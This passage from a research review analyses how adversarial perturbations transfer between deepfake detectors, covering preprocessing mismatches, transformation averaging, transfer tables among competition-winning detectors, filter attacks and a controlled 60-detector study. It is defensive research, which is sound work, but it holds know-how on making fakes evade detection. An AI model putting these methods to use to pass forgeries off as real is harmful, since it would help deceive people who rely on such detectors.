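The resizing method mattered much less. Switching the target system between three common methods that blend neighbouring pixels changed the similarity by at most 0.04. The exception was an attack made through nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest. It had almost no effect when the target used any of the other methods, leaving the altered photographs with a similarity of 0.99 to the originals. This would follow from the gradient formula for a whole detector if the perturbation was confined to isolated pixels and averaging then diluted it. But that does not explain why the attack was also weak against its own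 pipeline, where the similarity was 0.87. Two other attacks, which blurred or moved the image while making the perturbation, did not fail in this way.

These tests kept the face box from the original photograph, but a real system would have to find the face again in the altered one. When Croft and colleagues ran the same face detector on the altered photographs, the new box had an average overlap of 0.93 to 0.94 with the old one (the area they shared divided by the total area they covered). For two boxes 300 pixels wide, an overlap of 0.93 is equivalent to a sideways shift of about 11 pixels. The change in the box weakened the strongest attack from a similarity of −0.58 to −0.30. A perturbation can therefore weaken its own effect by moving the crop, even if the attacker knows the whole pipeline.

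Preprocessing had a much smaller effect on transfer between ImageNet classifiers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* that earlier studies often skipped the target's own resizing and cropping. They made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them on ten classifiers. Restoring each classifier's usual preprocessing raised average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%. All the images had been classified correctly before the attack, so the attack's success rate fell from 13.84% to 12.21%. These classifiers mostly resize the whole photograph and trim its edges, which is a milder change than switching face detectors. The attack was also weak to begin with.

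Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much ignoring preprocessing weakens attacks that repeatedly query the target. These are not transfer attacks, but the results show how much of a perturbation can be wasted. The target was a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and the figures below are the average perturbation lengths one attack needed to fool it.

| Preprocessing | Attack that ignores it | Attack that allows for it |
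|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resize from 1,024 to 224 pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear resize (blends neighbouring pixels) from 1,024 to 224 pixels | 25.5 | 6.0 |

The first two penalties follow from the share of pixels each step keeps. A crop from 256 to 224 pixels removes about 23% of the image, so a perturbation spread evenly over the whole image must be 256/224, or 1.14, times as long for the part that remains to have the original length. Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels keeps fewer than 5% of the pixels, so the same calculation gives a factor of about 4.6, close to the measured 4.5.

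Most deepfake studies limit the change to each pixel instead of the perturbation's total length, so changing pixels that are later discarded doesn't reduce how much an attacker can change the others. The attack can still fail if it leaves the pixels that preprocessing keeps unaltered. Keeping the preprocessing secret offers limited protection if the system answers queries, since Sitawarin and colleagues needed only about 49 answers on average to identify a typical resizing step.

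A similar mismatch occurs outside image processing. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) studied Magika, whose model reads only selected bytes of each file. Transfer from a single source model fell significantly when the target read bytes from different positions than the source did. Using several source models raised the success rate above 90%.

### Transformation averaging

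An attacker who does not know the target's preprocessing can make a perturbation that works on average over many possible versions of it. This is transformation averaging, also called expectation over transformation (EoT). Let T be a collection of random changes to an image, such as small shifts and rescalings, and let F_y(x) be the probability that the source gives to the label y that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that solves:

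**maximise the average of F_y(t(x′)) over random t from T, with no pixel of x′ more than ε from the original.**

At each step, the software draws a few random transformations, calculates the gradient through each one and follows the average. Neekhara and colleagues shifted the image to imitate different face crops, shrank and re-enlarged it, and added noise. Mamede and colleagues also used small rotations, and aimed for the source model to misclassify the image by a margin.

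Averaging favours patterns that do not depend on exact alignment. Suppose that a linear classifier's weights form a wave with a period of 4 pixels. Averaged over all shifts from 2 pixels left to 2 pixels right, the wave cancels completely, while a wave with a period of 64 pixels keeps over 99% of its strength. These are the finest and broadest waves in the earlier crop example, where the larger face box would also remove the first and preserve most of the second.

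Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Deepfakes*, tested whether averaging over blur, noise, shifts and rescaling helps a perturbation survive video compression. The average did not include compression. They attacked two detectors, XceptionNet and the smaller MesoNet, with full access to each. They saved the altered fakes as a series of JPEG images and measured how many frames the same detector labelled "real".

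| Attack on XceptionNet | Average change (brightness range = 1) | Success, uncompressed | Success, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.004 | 99.85% | 58.46% |
| Plain, enlarged | 0.008 | 99.85% | 74.69% |
| With averaging, same size | 0.008 | 99.91% | 84.96% |
| With averaging, full version | 0.013 | 99.91% | 98.23% |

Averaging accounts for only part of the rise from 58.46% to 98.23%, because the full version also changes the image about three times as much. Doubling the size of the plain perturbation added 16 percentage points, and averaging at that size added another 10.

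The effect of compression also depended on the forgery and the detector. After compression, the plain attack still succeeded against XceptionNet 95.10% of the time on one kind of fake, but only about 43% of the time on two others. Against MesoNet, its success rate fell only from 98.15% to 92.72%. Without any attack, MesoNet was between 77% and 90% accurate on these kinds of fake, so it would have made some of its errors anyway.

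Perturbations made with averaging also survived heavy compression in H.264, a common format for online video, fooling XceptionNet on 80.39% of frames and MesoNet on 90.50%. Hussain and colleagues found that averaging also helped against a detector that analyses seven frames at a time. After JPEG compression, the plain attack succeeded 77.67% of the time and the averaged one 100%. These experiments show that a perturbation can survive processing, but they do not measure transfer to a different network because each attack was made and tested on the same detector.

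The main drawback of averaging is that it makes the change more visible. In experiments by Neekhara and colleagues, the average change rose from 0.0077 to 0.0135, although transfer to unseen detectors also improved. Averaging can also weaken the perturbation against the pipeline the attacker used to make it. When Croft and colleagues averaged over several face detectors and resizing methods, similarity on the original pipeline rose from −0.58 to −0.17, while success against the OpenCV system rose from 66% to 90%. The face detectors in the average came from the same software library as those in the test, so this result may not extend to an unfamiliar library.

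Random resizing can reduce transfer, as it did for Jiang and Chen's adversarially trained source model on ImageNet. They also tested it on versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training. Resizing improved transfer from the ordinarily trained version to another ImageNet classifier by 13.0 percentage points, but reduced it by 5.5 points when the source had been trained against changes of 0.5/255 and by 12.5 points at 2/255.

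Jiang and Chen suggest that averaging helps by removing noise from the gradient. When they altered images very slightly, the cosine similarity between the original and new gradients averaged only 0.64 for an ordinary ResNet-50, compared with 0.98 for an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network has little noise to remove, so resizing mainly distorts a gradient that was already useful. They consider this mechanism possible but not established, and the effect almost disappeared on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny images in 100 classes.

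## Transfer between complete deepfake detection systems

When Croft and colleagues changed only the face detector, attacks on the same network became much less effective. Deepfake detectors from different developers usually also contain different networks, trained in different ways. Neekhara and colleagues measured transfer between four such detectors. They attributed the failed transfers to differences in face crops, augmentation and preprocessing, and their results can be used to test that explanation.

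### Four detectors from one competition

The four detectors came from the top three teams in the Deepfake Detection Challenge. Selim Seferbekov, who won, built one, Team WM built two, and NTech Lab built one. Each team wrote notes on how it trained its detectors. Seferbekov published his in *DeepFake Detection (DFDC) Solution*, under the username selimsef. Team WM's members, Zhao, Cui and Zhou, published theirs with their code. Aryan6192 reposted NTech Lab's notes in *Deepfake Detection Challenge*.

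| | Seferbekov B7 | NTech Lab B7 | WM Xception | WM B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | EfficientNet-B7 | EfficientNet-B7 | Xception | EfficientNet-B3 |
| Face detector | MTCNN | DSFD | RetinaFace | RetinaFace |
| Input size in pixels | 380 × 380 | 224 × 192 | Not given | Not given |
| Starting weights | Noisy Student | Noisy Student | The team's earlier Xception detector | ImageNet |
| AUC on the competition's test set | 71.7% | 71.7% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

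Both B7 detectors started with weights from Noisy Student, a method that trains an ImageNet classifier partly on labels produced by another network.

The developers' augmentations had little in common:

- Seferbekov used JPEG compression, noise, blur, colour changes, small rotations and rescalings, and also hid parts of the face.
- NTech Lab varied the video compression, erased random patches and blended each fake face with the matching real one.
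- Team WM used WS-DAN, a method that finds the parts of a face that most influence the network and then enlarges or hides them.

None of the notes gives the normalisation constants, but normalisation affects a perturbation much less than cropping or resizing does.

The detectors had the same training data, however. According to Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), all the winners fine-tuned their networks only on the competition's own videos. Differences in training forgeries therefore can't explain why adversarial examples transferred better between some pairs of detectors than others.

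An AUC of about 72% is low, but half of the competition's test videos came from the internet and were much harder than the organisers' own. *Improving Deepfake Detection by Mixing Top Solutions of the DFDC* (Trabelsi, Pic and Dugelay) reports accuracies between 90.9% and 93.9% for the top five entries on the 5,000 test videos the organisers made. Neekhara and colleagues also used the organisers' videos for their attacks.

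### Transfer rates with a plain attack

Neekhara and colleagues took 100 real and 100 fake videos, 30,300 frames in all, and tried to reverse the source detector's labels. They altered each frame in small steps, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, until that detector gave the wrong label a score above 0.99. They reassembled the frames into videos and ran all four detectors on them.

The table shows the share of videos for which the attack succeeded. The second column gives the largest change to any pixel in a frame, averaged over the frames, as a fraction of the brightness range.

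| Source | Change | Seferbekov B7 | NTech Lab B7 | WM Xception | WM B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seferbekov B7 | 0.007 | 100% | 59.5% | 57.0% | 38.5% |
| NTech Lab B7 | 0.013 | 94.0% | 100% | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| WM Xception | 0.006 | 13.0% | 12.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| WM B3 | 0.005 | 21.0% | 15.5% | 22.0% | 100% |

Every attack succeeded on its own source. In the twelve cases where the source and target differed, the average success rate was 38.4%.

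These rates varied mostly with the source detector. Average transfer was 70.0% from NTech Lab's detector, 51.7% from Seferbekov's, 19.5% from WM B3 and 12.5% from WM Xception. The averages for the four targets were much closer together, between 29.2% and 48.5%.

Small differences between these rates may be due to chance. With 200 videos, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The rates may also include videos that the target had misclassified before the attack. Neekhara and colleagues report leaving these out, but every rate in the table is a multiple of 0.5%, as it would be if the total were always 200. A constant total of 200 would fit their report only if all four detectors initially classified every video correctly. The complete entries misclassified about 7% of the organisers' test videos, so if these errors counted as successes, they could make up a large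 part of a 12% success rate.

### Whether different face crops explain the failures

Mismatched face crops were probably not the main obstacle to transfer. The two Team WM detectors use the same face detector, and Zhao and colleagues trained both networks on the same set of aligned face images, yet only 12.0% of attacks transferred from WM Xception to WM B3, and 22.0% in the other direction. The two B7 detectors use different face detectors, augmentations and input sizes, but 59.5% of attacks transferred between them in one direction and 94.0% in the other.

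Because sources differ so much, comparing targets for the same source is fairer. Attacks made on WM Xception succeeded 13.0% of the time on Seferbekov's detector, 12.5% on NTech Lab's and 12.0% on WM B3, the only one of the three that uses the same face detector as WM Xception. Attacks made on WM B3 succeeded 22.0% of the time on WM Xception, which shares its face detector, and 21.0% on Seferbekov's detector, which does not. Sharing a face detector made no visible difference in either case.

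Face crops may still matter. Attacks made on the Team WM detectors transferred so poorly with matching crops that different crops could hardly have reduced transfer further. Some of the crops may also have been similar, since Croft and colleagues found that attacks survived a switch between MTCNN and RetinaFace. But the low transfer between the Team WM detectors must have another cause, such as differences in what the two networks learned.

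Neekhara and colleagues observe that transfer was highest between detectors with the same architecture. NTech Lab's examples support this, as they fooled Seferbekov's detector far more often than either Team WM detector. Seferbekov's examples are weaker evidence, because they fooled NTech Lab's detector, which has the same backbone, 59.5% of the time and WM Xception 57.0% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. Examples from both B7 detectors also fooled Xception more often than they fooled EfficientNet-B3, even though B3 is in the same family of architectures as B7.

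The B7 detectors also share their starting weights, which may matter as much as their architecture. Two networks that begin with the same weights may keep some of the same features after further training, including non-robust ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of shared weights from that of shared architecture, so Mamede and colleagues later varied the backbone under controlled conditions.

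The two B7 detectors are more vulnerable to each other's adversarial examples, but their errors on unaltered videos overlap no more with each other than with Team WM's. Trabelsi and colleagues calculated the share of errors that each pair of complete entries had in common. The two B7 entries, Seferbekov's and NTech Lab's, shared 47%, while Team WM's shared 48% with each of them. (This assumes that their table uses the new ranking they adopt after running the entries again. Under the original ranking, the two B7 entries shared only 41%, the lowest of the three figures.) The overlap would be below 10% if the entries made errors independently, so they clearly tend to fail on some of the same videos.

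### Transfer rates with transformation averaging

Neekhara and colleagues repeated the attack with transformation averaging, again with a budget of 16/255.

| Source | Change | Seferbekov B7 | NTech Lab B7 | WM Xception | WM B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seferbekov B7 | 0.010 | 100% | 89.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% |
| NTech Lab B7 | 0.018 | 99.0% | 100% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| WM Xception | 0.018 | 49.0% | 33.5% | 100% | 46.0% |
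| WM B3 | 0.008 | 46.5% | 35.0% | 47.5% | 100% |

Transfer improved in all twelve cases, by between 5 and 36 percentage points, and the average rose from 38.4% to 60.7%.

With averaging, transfer between the two Team WM detectors rose from 12.0% to 46.0% in one direction and from 22.0% to 47.5% in the other. The average gain was 29.8 points, compared with 20.8 for the other ten cases, though some of those had less room to improve. Transfer between the Team WM detectors should have improved little if averaging only helped the attack cope with different face crops, so averaging must also help in some other way.

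It may favour broad patterns that many networks respond to, or remove noise from the source's gradient, as Jiang and Chen suggested for random resizing.

The perturbations were also about 75% larger on average, and three times as large for WM Xception, because the attack continued until it succeeded under the random transformations too. A plain attack with equally large perturbations might have produced much of the improvement, as it did when Hussain and colleagues enlarged their plain perturbation before testing it on compressed images. Neekhara and colleagues did not make this comparison, so their tables don't show how much of the gain came from averaging.

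Perturbation size does not explain all the differences in transfer. Plain perturbations made on NTech Lab's detector had an average change of 0.013 and transferred 70.0% of the time. Perturbations made on Seferbekov's detector with averaging had a smaller average change, 0.010, but transferred 74.5% of the time. WM B3's examples gained almost as much in transfer as WM Xception's, although their perturbations grew by only about 60%.

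### Why NTech Lab's detector was the best source

Adversarial examples made against NTech Lab's detector transferred best in both experiments. With averaging, they fooled every other detector at least 72% of the time. Transfer in the opposite direction was sometimes much weaker. In the plain experiment, 66.5% of the examples made against NTech Lab's detector fooled WM Xception, but only 12.5% of those made against WM Xception fooled NTech Lab's detector.

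Neekhara and colleagues infer that NTech Lab's detector is relatively robust because fooling it took the largest perturbation. This would fit the finding by Springer and colleagues that slightly robust networks make better sources of transferable adversarial examples. A larger perturbation is also more likely to push an example across another detector's decision boundary, whichever detector it was made to fool.

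Perturbation size again explains only part of the difference in transfer. With averaging, the perturbations made on WM Xception had the same average change as those made on NTech Lab's detector, 0.018, but transferred about half as often (42.8% against 82.5%). In the plain experiment, perturbations made on Seferbekov's detector transferred much better than those made on WM Xception, even though they were nearly the same size. These figures measure only the most altered pixel in each frame, so one perturbation could have changed the rest of the face more than another.

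If NTech Lab's detector were generally robust, it should also have been hard to fool with examples made on the other detectors. Those examples fooled it 29.2% of the time on average in the plain experiment, the lowest rate of the four, but the comparison is unfair because the other three averages include examples made on NTech Lab's detector, which transferred best. The table below compares how often examples from each of the other sources fooled NTech Lab's detector and the remaining targets.

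| Source | NTech Lab B7, plain | Other targets, plain | NTech Lab B7, averaging | Other targets, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seferbekov B7 | 59.5% | 57.0% and 38.5% | 89.0% | 72.5% and 62.0% |
| WM Xception | 12.5% | 13.0% and 12.0% | 33.5% | 49.0% and 46.0% |
| WM B3 | 15.5% | 21.0% and 22.0% | 35.0% | 46.5% and 47.5% |

NTech Lab's detector was the hardest to fool with WM B3's adversarial examples, and also with WM Xception's when the attack used averaging. But it was the easiest to fool with Seferbekov's examples in both experiments. It may need a larger perturbation in a white-box attack without being especially resistant to transferred examples.

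NTech Lab's training method may be another reason for the larger perturbations. The team mixed each fake face with the corresponding real face from the original video in a random proportion and used the proportion of fake as the label, so a blend that was 70% fake had a label of 0.7. The detector therefore learned to change its score gradually between a real face and its fake counterpart. Adversarial examples made on a model with a smoother score often transfer better, as Demontis and colleagues found with digits.

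Mixing also made the predictions less confident, according to NTech Lab's notes. The attack continued until the wrong label scored above 0.99, so a less confident network would have required a larger change to the image even if its decision boundary was no further away. NTech Lab increased the confidence of its scores in a separate step after the network, and Neekhara and colleagues don't specify whether their attack included that step.

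Seferbekov's B7 detector can also use finer detail than NTech Lab's. NTech Lab's input is 224 pixels along its longer side, compared with 380 for Seferbekov's. A perturbation made on Seferbekov's detector could therefore lose detail when NTech Lab's software shrinks the face, while one made on NTech Lab's detector would survive in Seferbekov's larger input. This might help explain why transfer was 94.0% in one direction and 59.5% in the other. But NTech Lab reports that most faces in the training videos were smaller than 224 by 192 pixels. Both systems would enlarge such faces, so neither would lose much detail.

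The number of networks in each detector may matter too. Seferbekov's complete entry combined seven EfficientNet-B7 networks, and NTech Lab's combined three. Neekhara and colleagues list one classifier for each but don't specify whether they attacked a single network or the whole group. Liu and colleagues found that targeted examples transferred better when made on several networks at once. If the B7 detectors were groups, this alone could have made them better sources of transferable examples than the two Team WM detectors, which Neekhara and colleagues attacked separately.

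Four systems are too few to choose between these explanations. NTech Lab's detector differs from the others in face detection, input size, augmentation and perhaps the number of networks, and any of these could have made it the best source.

### One perturbation for every video

Neekhara and colleagues also made universal perturbations, in which a single pattern is added to every frame of every video. They used a separate set of 100 videos to make one pattern that passes fakes off as real and another that does the reverse. The budget was much larger, at 40/255, and the attack used all of it. Each pattern therefore changed some pixels by more than ten times the average for the frame-by-frame attack with averaging, which made the changes easier to see.

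Every universal perturbation fooled its source detector on all the videos. The perturbations fooled other detectors 67.9% of the time on average, ranging from 20.0% to 94.5%. The lowest rate was again from WM Xception to WM B3, even though they share a face detector. The same perturbation fooled Seferbekov's detector 77.5% of the time. A large perturbation can therefore transfer better to a detector with a different face crop than to one with the same crop.

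### Filters that fool one detector and help another

A different kind of attack transferred much less well between two other detectors. *2D-Malafide* (Galdi, Panariello and colleagues, 2024) used a filter that replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. A 3 by 3 filter has nine positions to adjust, while an 81 by 81 filter has 6,561. The researchers made one filter for each of five forgery methods, using 1,399 images, and tested it on 599 others. The filters could change a pixel by any amount. Even small filters gave faces unnatural colours, and large ones could make them unrecognisable.

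The detectors were CADDM and SBI. CADDM learns to focus on small areas of the face so that it relies less on the person's identity, and SBI trains on fakes made by blending two altered versions of the same face. Both have EfficientNet backbones (B3 for CADDM and B4 for SBI) and were trained on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of real and fake videos.

Galdi and colleagues measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misclassifies the same fraction of real and fake images. Random guessing gives 50%. The table shows averages over the five forgery methods.

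| Filter size | Made on CADDM: error of CADDM | Made on CADDM: error of SBI | Made on SBI: error of SBI | Made on SBI: error of CADDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.2% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 3 × 3 | 3.6% | 6.8% | 10.4% | 3.4% |
| 9 × 9 | 6.5% | 7.5% | 28.3% | 1.7% |
| 27 × 27 | 48.9% | 7.2% | 35.0% | 2.5% |
| 81 × 81 | 55.4% | 6.4% | 32.2% | 3.5% |

The largest filters made CADDM no better than guessing but raised SBI's error rate by only a few percentage points. Filters made on SBI hardly affected CADDM.

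In 6 of the 40 transfer tests, the filter reduced the target's error rate. The clearest example was on fakes made with FaceShifter, a face-swapping method. An 81 by 81 filter made on CADDM raised CADDM's error rate from 1.34% to 64.00%, while SBI's fell from 7.14% to 2.16%. A negative cosine in the gradient formula would produce this result, because a change that pushed CADDM towards "real" would push SBI towards "fake". The distortion may have hidden the evidence that CADDM used while adding something that SBI treats as a sign of forgery.

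Some of these comparisons are uncertain. SBI's error rates without a filter are all multiples of 1/140, but its rates with a filter fit the 599 test images. The unfiltered rates may therefore come from a different test set, or from whole videos instead of single images. That would affect both the apparent improvements and the apparent damage on SBI. CADDM's error rates all fit the 599 images. Two of the six improvements were on CADDM, but in both cases the error rate fell only from 1.34% to 0.67%, a difference of about four images.

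The equal error rate can also understate an attack's effect on a detector in use, because it depends on how the scores rank the images, with the threshold chosen after the attack. If a filter lowered the scores of all the fakes but left them above those of the real images, the equal error rate would stay the same, even though a detector with a fixed threshold might miss every fake.

Although CADDM and SBI have similar backbones and learned from the same collection of videos, differences in the evidence they learned to use are a more likely cause of the low transfer here than misaligned face crops. Heat maps give some support to this, since CADDM's response to one kind of fake was concentrated around the eyes and eyebrows, while SBI's was spread more widely over the centre of the face. Misaligned crops are an unlikely cause because a filter does the same thing at every position, so moving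 the crop by a few pixels moves the filtered face without disrupting the pattern. Resizing could still matter because it changes the filter's size relative to the face.

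## A controlled comparison of sixty detectors

Detectors from different developers differ in so many ways that researchers can't trace a failed transfer to any one difference. Mamede and colleagues instead trained 60 detectors of their own, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training fakes, and measured transfer between all of them.

| Property | Versions |
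|---|---|
| Backbone | ResNet34, Xception and EfficientNet-B4 (convolutional networks); DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T (transformers) |
| Pretraining | Object recognition on ImageNet; face recognition |
| Training fakes | Face swaps; reenactments; entirely synthetic faces; edited faces; all four kinds together |

Before seeing any deepfakes, half of the detectors were pretrained to recognise objects, and the other half to tell people apart by their faces. The fakes came from *DF40* (Yan, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a collection covering 40 forgery methods. Every detector trained on the same real faces, taken from FaceForensics++.

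Mamede and colleagues chose 2,000 fakes, divided equally among the four kinds, and tried to make each one pass as real with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They ran two attacks on each of the 60 detectors and tested every altered image on all 60. This gave 3,540 ordered pairs of different source and target detectors for each attack. They calculated the success rate using only fakes that the target had labelled correctly before the attack.

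### How accurate the detectors are

The 48 detectors trained on a single kind of fake averaged an AUC of 93.1% on that kind. Across all 60 detectors, the average was 75.3% on a mixture of all four kinds and 62.6% on a second dataset, built from Celeb-DF. The 12 detectors trained on all four kinds averaged about 86% on the mixture.

Seven detectors had an AUC below 50% on the second dataset, worse than guessing, and five of them had trained only on reenactments. Yan and colleagues found a likely reason when some of their own detectors failed in the same way. The reenacted faces in DF40 are blurrier than the real ones, so a detector can do well in training by treating low resolution as a sign of forgery. It then fails on test data where the fakes are sharper than the real faces.

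This limits how far the transfer rates apply to good detectors. A weak detector may label many fakes correctly by only a small margin, so almost any disturbance could reverse those labels. Mamede and colleagues do not report how often random noise of the same size would have reversed them.

### Whether preprocessing was the same

All 60 detectors almost certainly received the same face crops. The paper describes no cropping step, and DF40 doesn't require one because its images come with the faces already cropped, according to the dataset's download page (YZY-stack, *DF40*). Augmentation was also the same for every detector: random flips, blur, colour changes and JPEG compression.

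The detectors still differed in two small ways. The five Xception detectors pretrained on ImageNet received images 256 pixels wide, while the other 55 received images 224 pixels wide. The normalisation constants also depended on the pretraining, but normalisation has little effect on a perturbation. The difference in image size doesn't explain the main findings, which still held when Mamede and colleagues left out all the Xception detectors so that the remaining 50 had the same input size.

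The experiment therefore removes nearly all the differences that Neekhara and colleagues used to explain uneven transfer. Any failures must mostly have other causes. For the same reason, it can't measure how much further transfer would fall if the detectors cropped or resized faces differently.

### The two attacks

Each detector has its own threshold for calling an image fake, so both attacks work with the distance between the score and that threshold. If p is the detector's score for "fake" and τ is the threshold, the margin is:

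**m = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(τ/(1 − τ))**

A positive margin means "fake" and a negative one means "real". For a detector with a threshold of 0.3, for example, a score of 0.6 gives a margin of 1.25. Lowering the score to 0.4 would not fool this detector, because the margin would still be 0.44.

The first attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing a model against an attacker with full access. Mamede and colleagues used three of its parts. One follows the gradient, one searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and one tries random square patches and keeps those that help. They left out a fourth because it needs at least three classes.

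The second is a margin attack with transformation averaging. It looks for a perturbation δ, within the budget, that makes this quantity as small as possible:

**the average of max(m(T(x + δ)) + κ, 0) over random transformations T**

The transformations are slight rotations, shifts and rescalings, with a little noise. The constant κ makes the attack continue past the boundary, because a transformed image contributes to the average unless its margin is κ or more below zero.

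Averaging and moving further past the source's boundary should both improve transfer. Mamede and colleagues changed both at once, so their results don't show how much each contributes.

### Average transfer

| | AutoAttack | Margin attack with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| White-box success, mean | 99.78% | 99.96% |
| Transfer, mean | 7.21% | 19.52% |
| Transfer, median over targets | 6.22% | 17.22% |

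Adversarial examples from both attacks almost always fooled the detector they were made on, so weak attacks don't explain the low transfer rates. Mismatched face crops don't explain them either, because most adversarial examples failed on another detector that was trained with the same augmentation and received the same crop, nearly always at the same size.

Neekhara and colleagues found higher transfer between their four detectors, at 38.4% without averaging, even though the detectors' pipelines differed. The comparison is rough because they used twice the budget and counted videos instead of images. Serrano and colleagues also report higher rates, for a smaller group of detectors.

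### What the source and target have in common

To find out which shared properties matter, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of detectors that shared a property with pairs that didn't, keeping the other properties of the source and target fixed. For example, one group contains the pairs in which the source had ImageNet pretraining and trained on face swaps, while the target had face-recognition pretraining and trained on reenactments. It has 36 pairs, one for each combination of backbones. The source and target share a backbone in six of these pairs but not in the other 30. The gain from sharing a backbone in this group is the average success rate of the six minus that of the 30. The overall gain is the average over 90 groups.

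The table shows the gain from sharing each property, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | Margin attack with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Pretraining | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
| Training fakes | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |
| Architecture family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |

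The row for architecture family leaves out pairs with the same backbone, and the row for training fakes leaves out detectors trained on all four kinds.

Each detector appears in 118 of the 3,540 pairs, so one unusual detector could affect many results. To account for this, Mamede and colleagues recalculated every gain with each detector left out in turn. All eight gains were still statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The main pattern also held when they removed any one backbone or any one set of training fakes.

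The study includes only one trained detector for each of the 60 combinations, so it doesn't measure whether attacks transfer differently to detectors with the same design but different random choices in training. This matters more for the transfer rate between any two particular detectors than for the gains, which are averaged over many detectors.

Sharing a backbone mattered most for AutoAttack. Based on the published averages, its success rate was roughly 25% between detectors with the same backbone and averaged less than 5% across all other pairs. For the margin attack, pretraining and the fakes used in training mattered more. Whether two detectors are similar enough for an attack to transfer therefore depends partly on the attack.

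Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same backbone respond similarly to small changes near an image, and that detectors trained on the same data rely on some of the same fragile features. AutoAttack would then mostly exploit the similar responses, and the margin attack would mostly exploit the shared features. This fits the earlier evidence that averaging removes fine patterns and keeps broad ones. But the researchers did not measure the detectors' gradients or internal features, so the explanation is untested.

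### Backbone or starting weights

Neekhara and colleagues' experiment couldn't separate the effect of a shared backbone from that of shared starting weights. The 60 detectors make this partly possible, because two detectors with the same backbone started from the same weights if they had the same pretraining and from different weights if they didn't.

Mamede and colleagues do not report these two cases separately, but their averages set limits on both. Under AutoAttack, the 1,800 pairs with different pretraining had average success rates of 2% in one direction and 3% in the other, and only 300 of them share a backbone. Even if every success had come from those 300, their average would be at most 18%, allowing for rounding. Given the gain of 22.34 points for a shared backbone, pairs that share both a backbone and pretraining must then average at least 27%. The true gap is probably wider, since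 some successes must have come from pairs with different backbones. Much of the apparent advantage of a shared backbone therefore depends on shared starting weights.

Shared pretraining also helped when the backbones were different, at least for the margin attack. Of the 870 groups behind the gain of 21.25 points, 750 compare detectors with different backbones. Even if the gain had been 100 points in each of the other 120 groups, it would have to average more than 8 points in these 750. Different backbones can't have the same starting weights, so this gain must come from something the networks learned. Mamede and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks kept non-robust features from ImageNet pretraining after further training on another task.

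The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of pretraining. Besides the normalisation constants, the learning rates differed, because Mamede and colleagues searched for suitable training settings for the detectors with face-recognition pretraining. The detectors pretrained on ImageNet were also more accurate, with an average AUC of 81.7% on the mixed fakes, compared with 68.8% for the others.

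### Training on the same kind of fake

Adversarial examples transferred better between detectors trained on the same kind of fake, as the shared-feature explanation predicts. But the gain was much larger for the margin attack than for AutoAttack.

Yan and colleagues' accuracy tests confirm that detectors learn different cues from different fakes. An Xception detector trained on entirely synthetic faces had an AUC of 99.9% on other synthetic faces made with the same methods, but 66.5% on face swaps. One trained on face swaps scored 99.1% on swaps and 81.0% on synthetic faces. But Yan and colleagues also found similar checkerboard patterns in the fine detail of some swapped, synthetic and edited faces. Many newer face-swapping methods generate the whole picture, background included, so they leave no join around the face for a detector to find. These similarities may be why some attacks still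 transferred between detectors trained on different fakes.

The average success rates for the margin attack, when the source and target had trained on the same fakes, were:

| Training fakes | Transfer between detectors |
|---|---|
| All four kinds | 37% |
| Reenactments | 33% |
| Face swaps | 32% |
| Entirely synthetic faces | 29% |
| Edited faces | 21% |

The 37% figure is probably the most relevant to detectors in use, because a developer who wants to catch every kind of forgery would train on a mixture of them. It is nearly twice the average for all pairs.

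Overlapping training data did not always help attacks transfer. Attacks succeeded 24% to 34% of the time between detectors trained on all four kinds of fake and those trained on swaps, reenactments or synthetic faces alone. The rate was only 13% to 14% for those trained on edited faces alone, although the full mixture includes edited faces. This may be because the edited faces are much less varied. Yan and colleagues list training images for only one of their five face-editing methods, so a detector trained on edited faces alone probably learned the traces of a single program.

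Part of the gain from shared training fakes could come from how the attacks work. Suppose the source trained only on synthetic faces and already labels a face swap "real". AutoAttack normally skips images that the source gets wrong, and the margin attack stops reducing the margin once it is far enough below zero. The image may then stay almost unchanged, so a target that trained on face swaps will still label it "fake", and this would count as a failed transfer.

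Mamede and colleagues do not report how often this happened. If it were common, detectors trained on all four kinds should be better sources than those trained on one, because they miss fewer fakes. They test this in the supplement and find almost no difference, though the estimate is imprecise.

### Whether direction matters

In the earlier comparison of complete systems, NTech Lab's detector was a much better source than the others. Mamede and colleagues tested whether any broad group of detectors has a similar advantage. For each pair of detectors, one from each of two groups, they subtracted the success rate in one direction from the rate in the other. The table gives the average difference in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive number means transfer was better in the direction named.

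| Direction | AutoAttack | Margin attack with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| From transformers to convolutional networks | −2.30 (−4.48 to −0.11) | 0.89 (−7.32 to 9.10) |
| From face-recognition to ImageNet pretraining | 0.94 (−2.06 to 3.94) | 5.96 (−1.25 to 13.17) |
| From all four kinds of fake to one kind | 0.29 (−5.17 to 5.76) | 0.81 (−14.92 to 16.53) |

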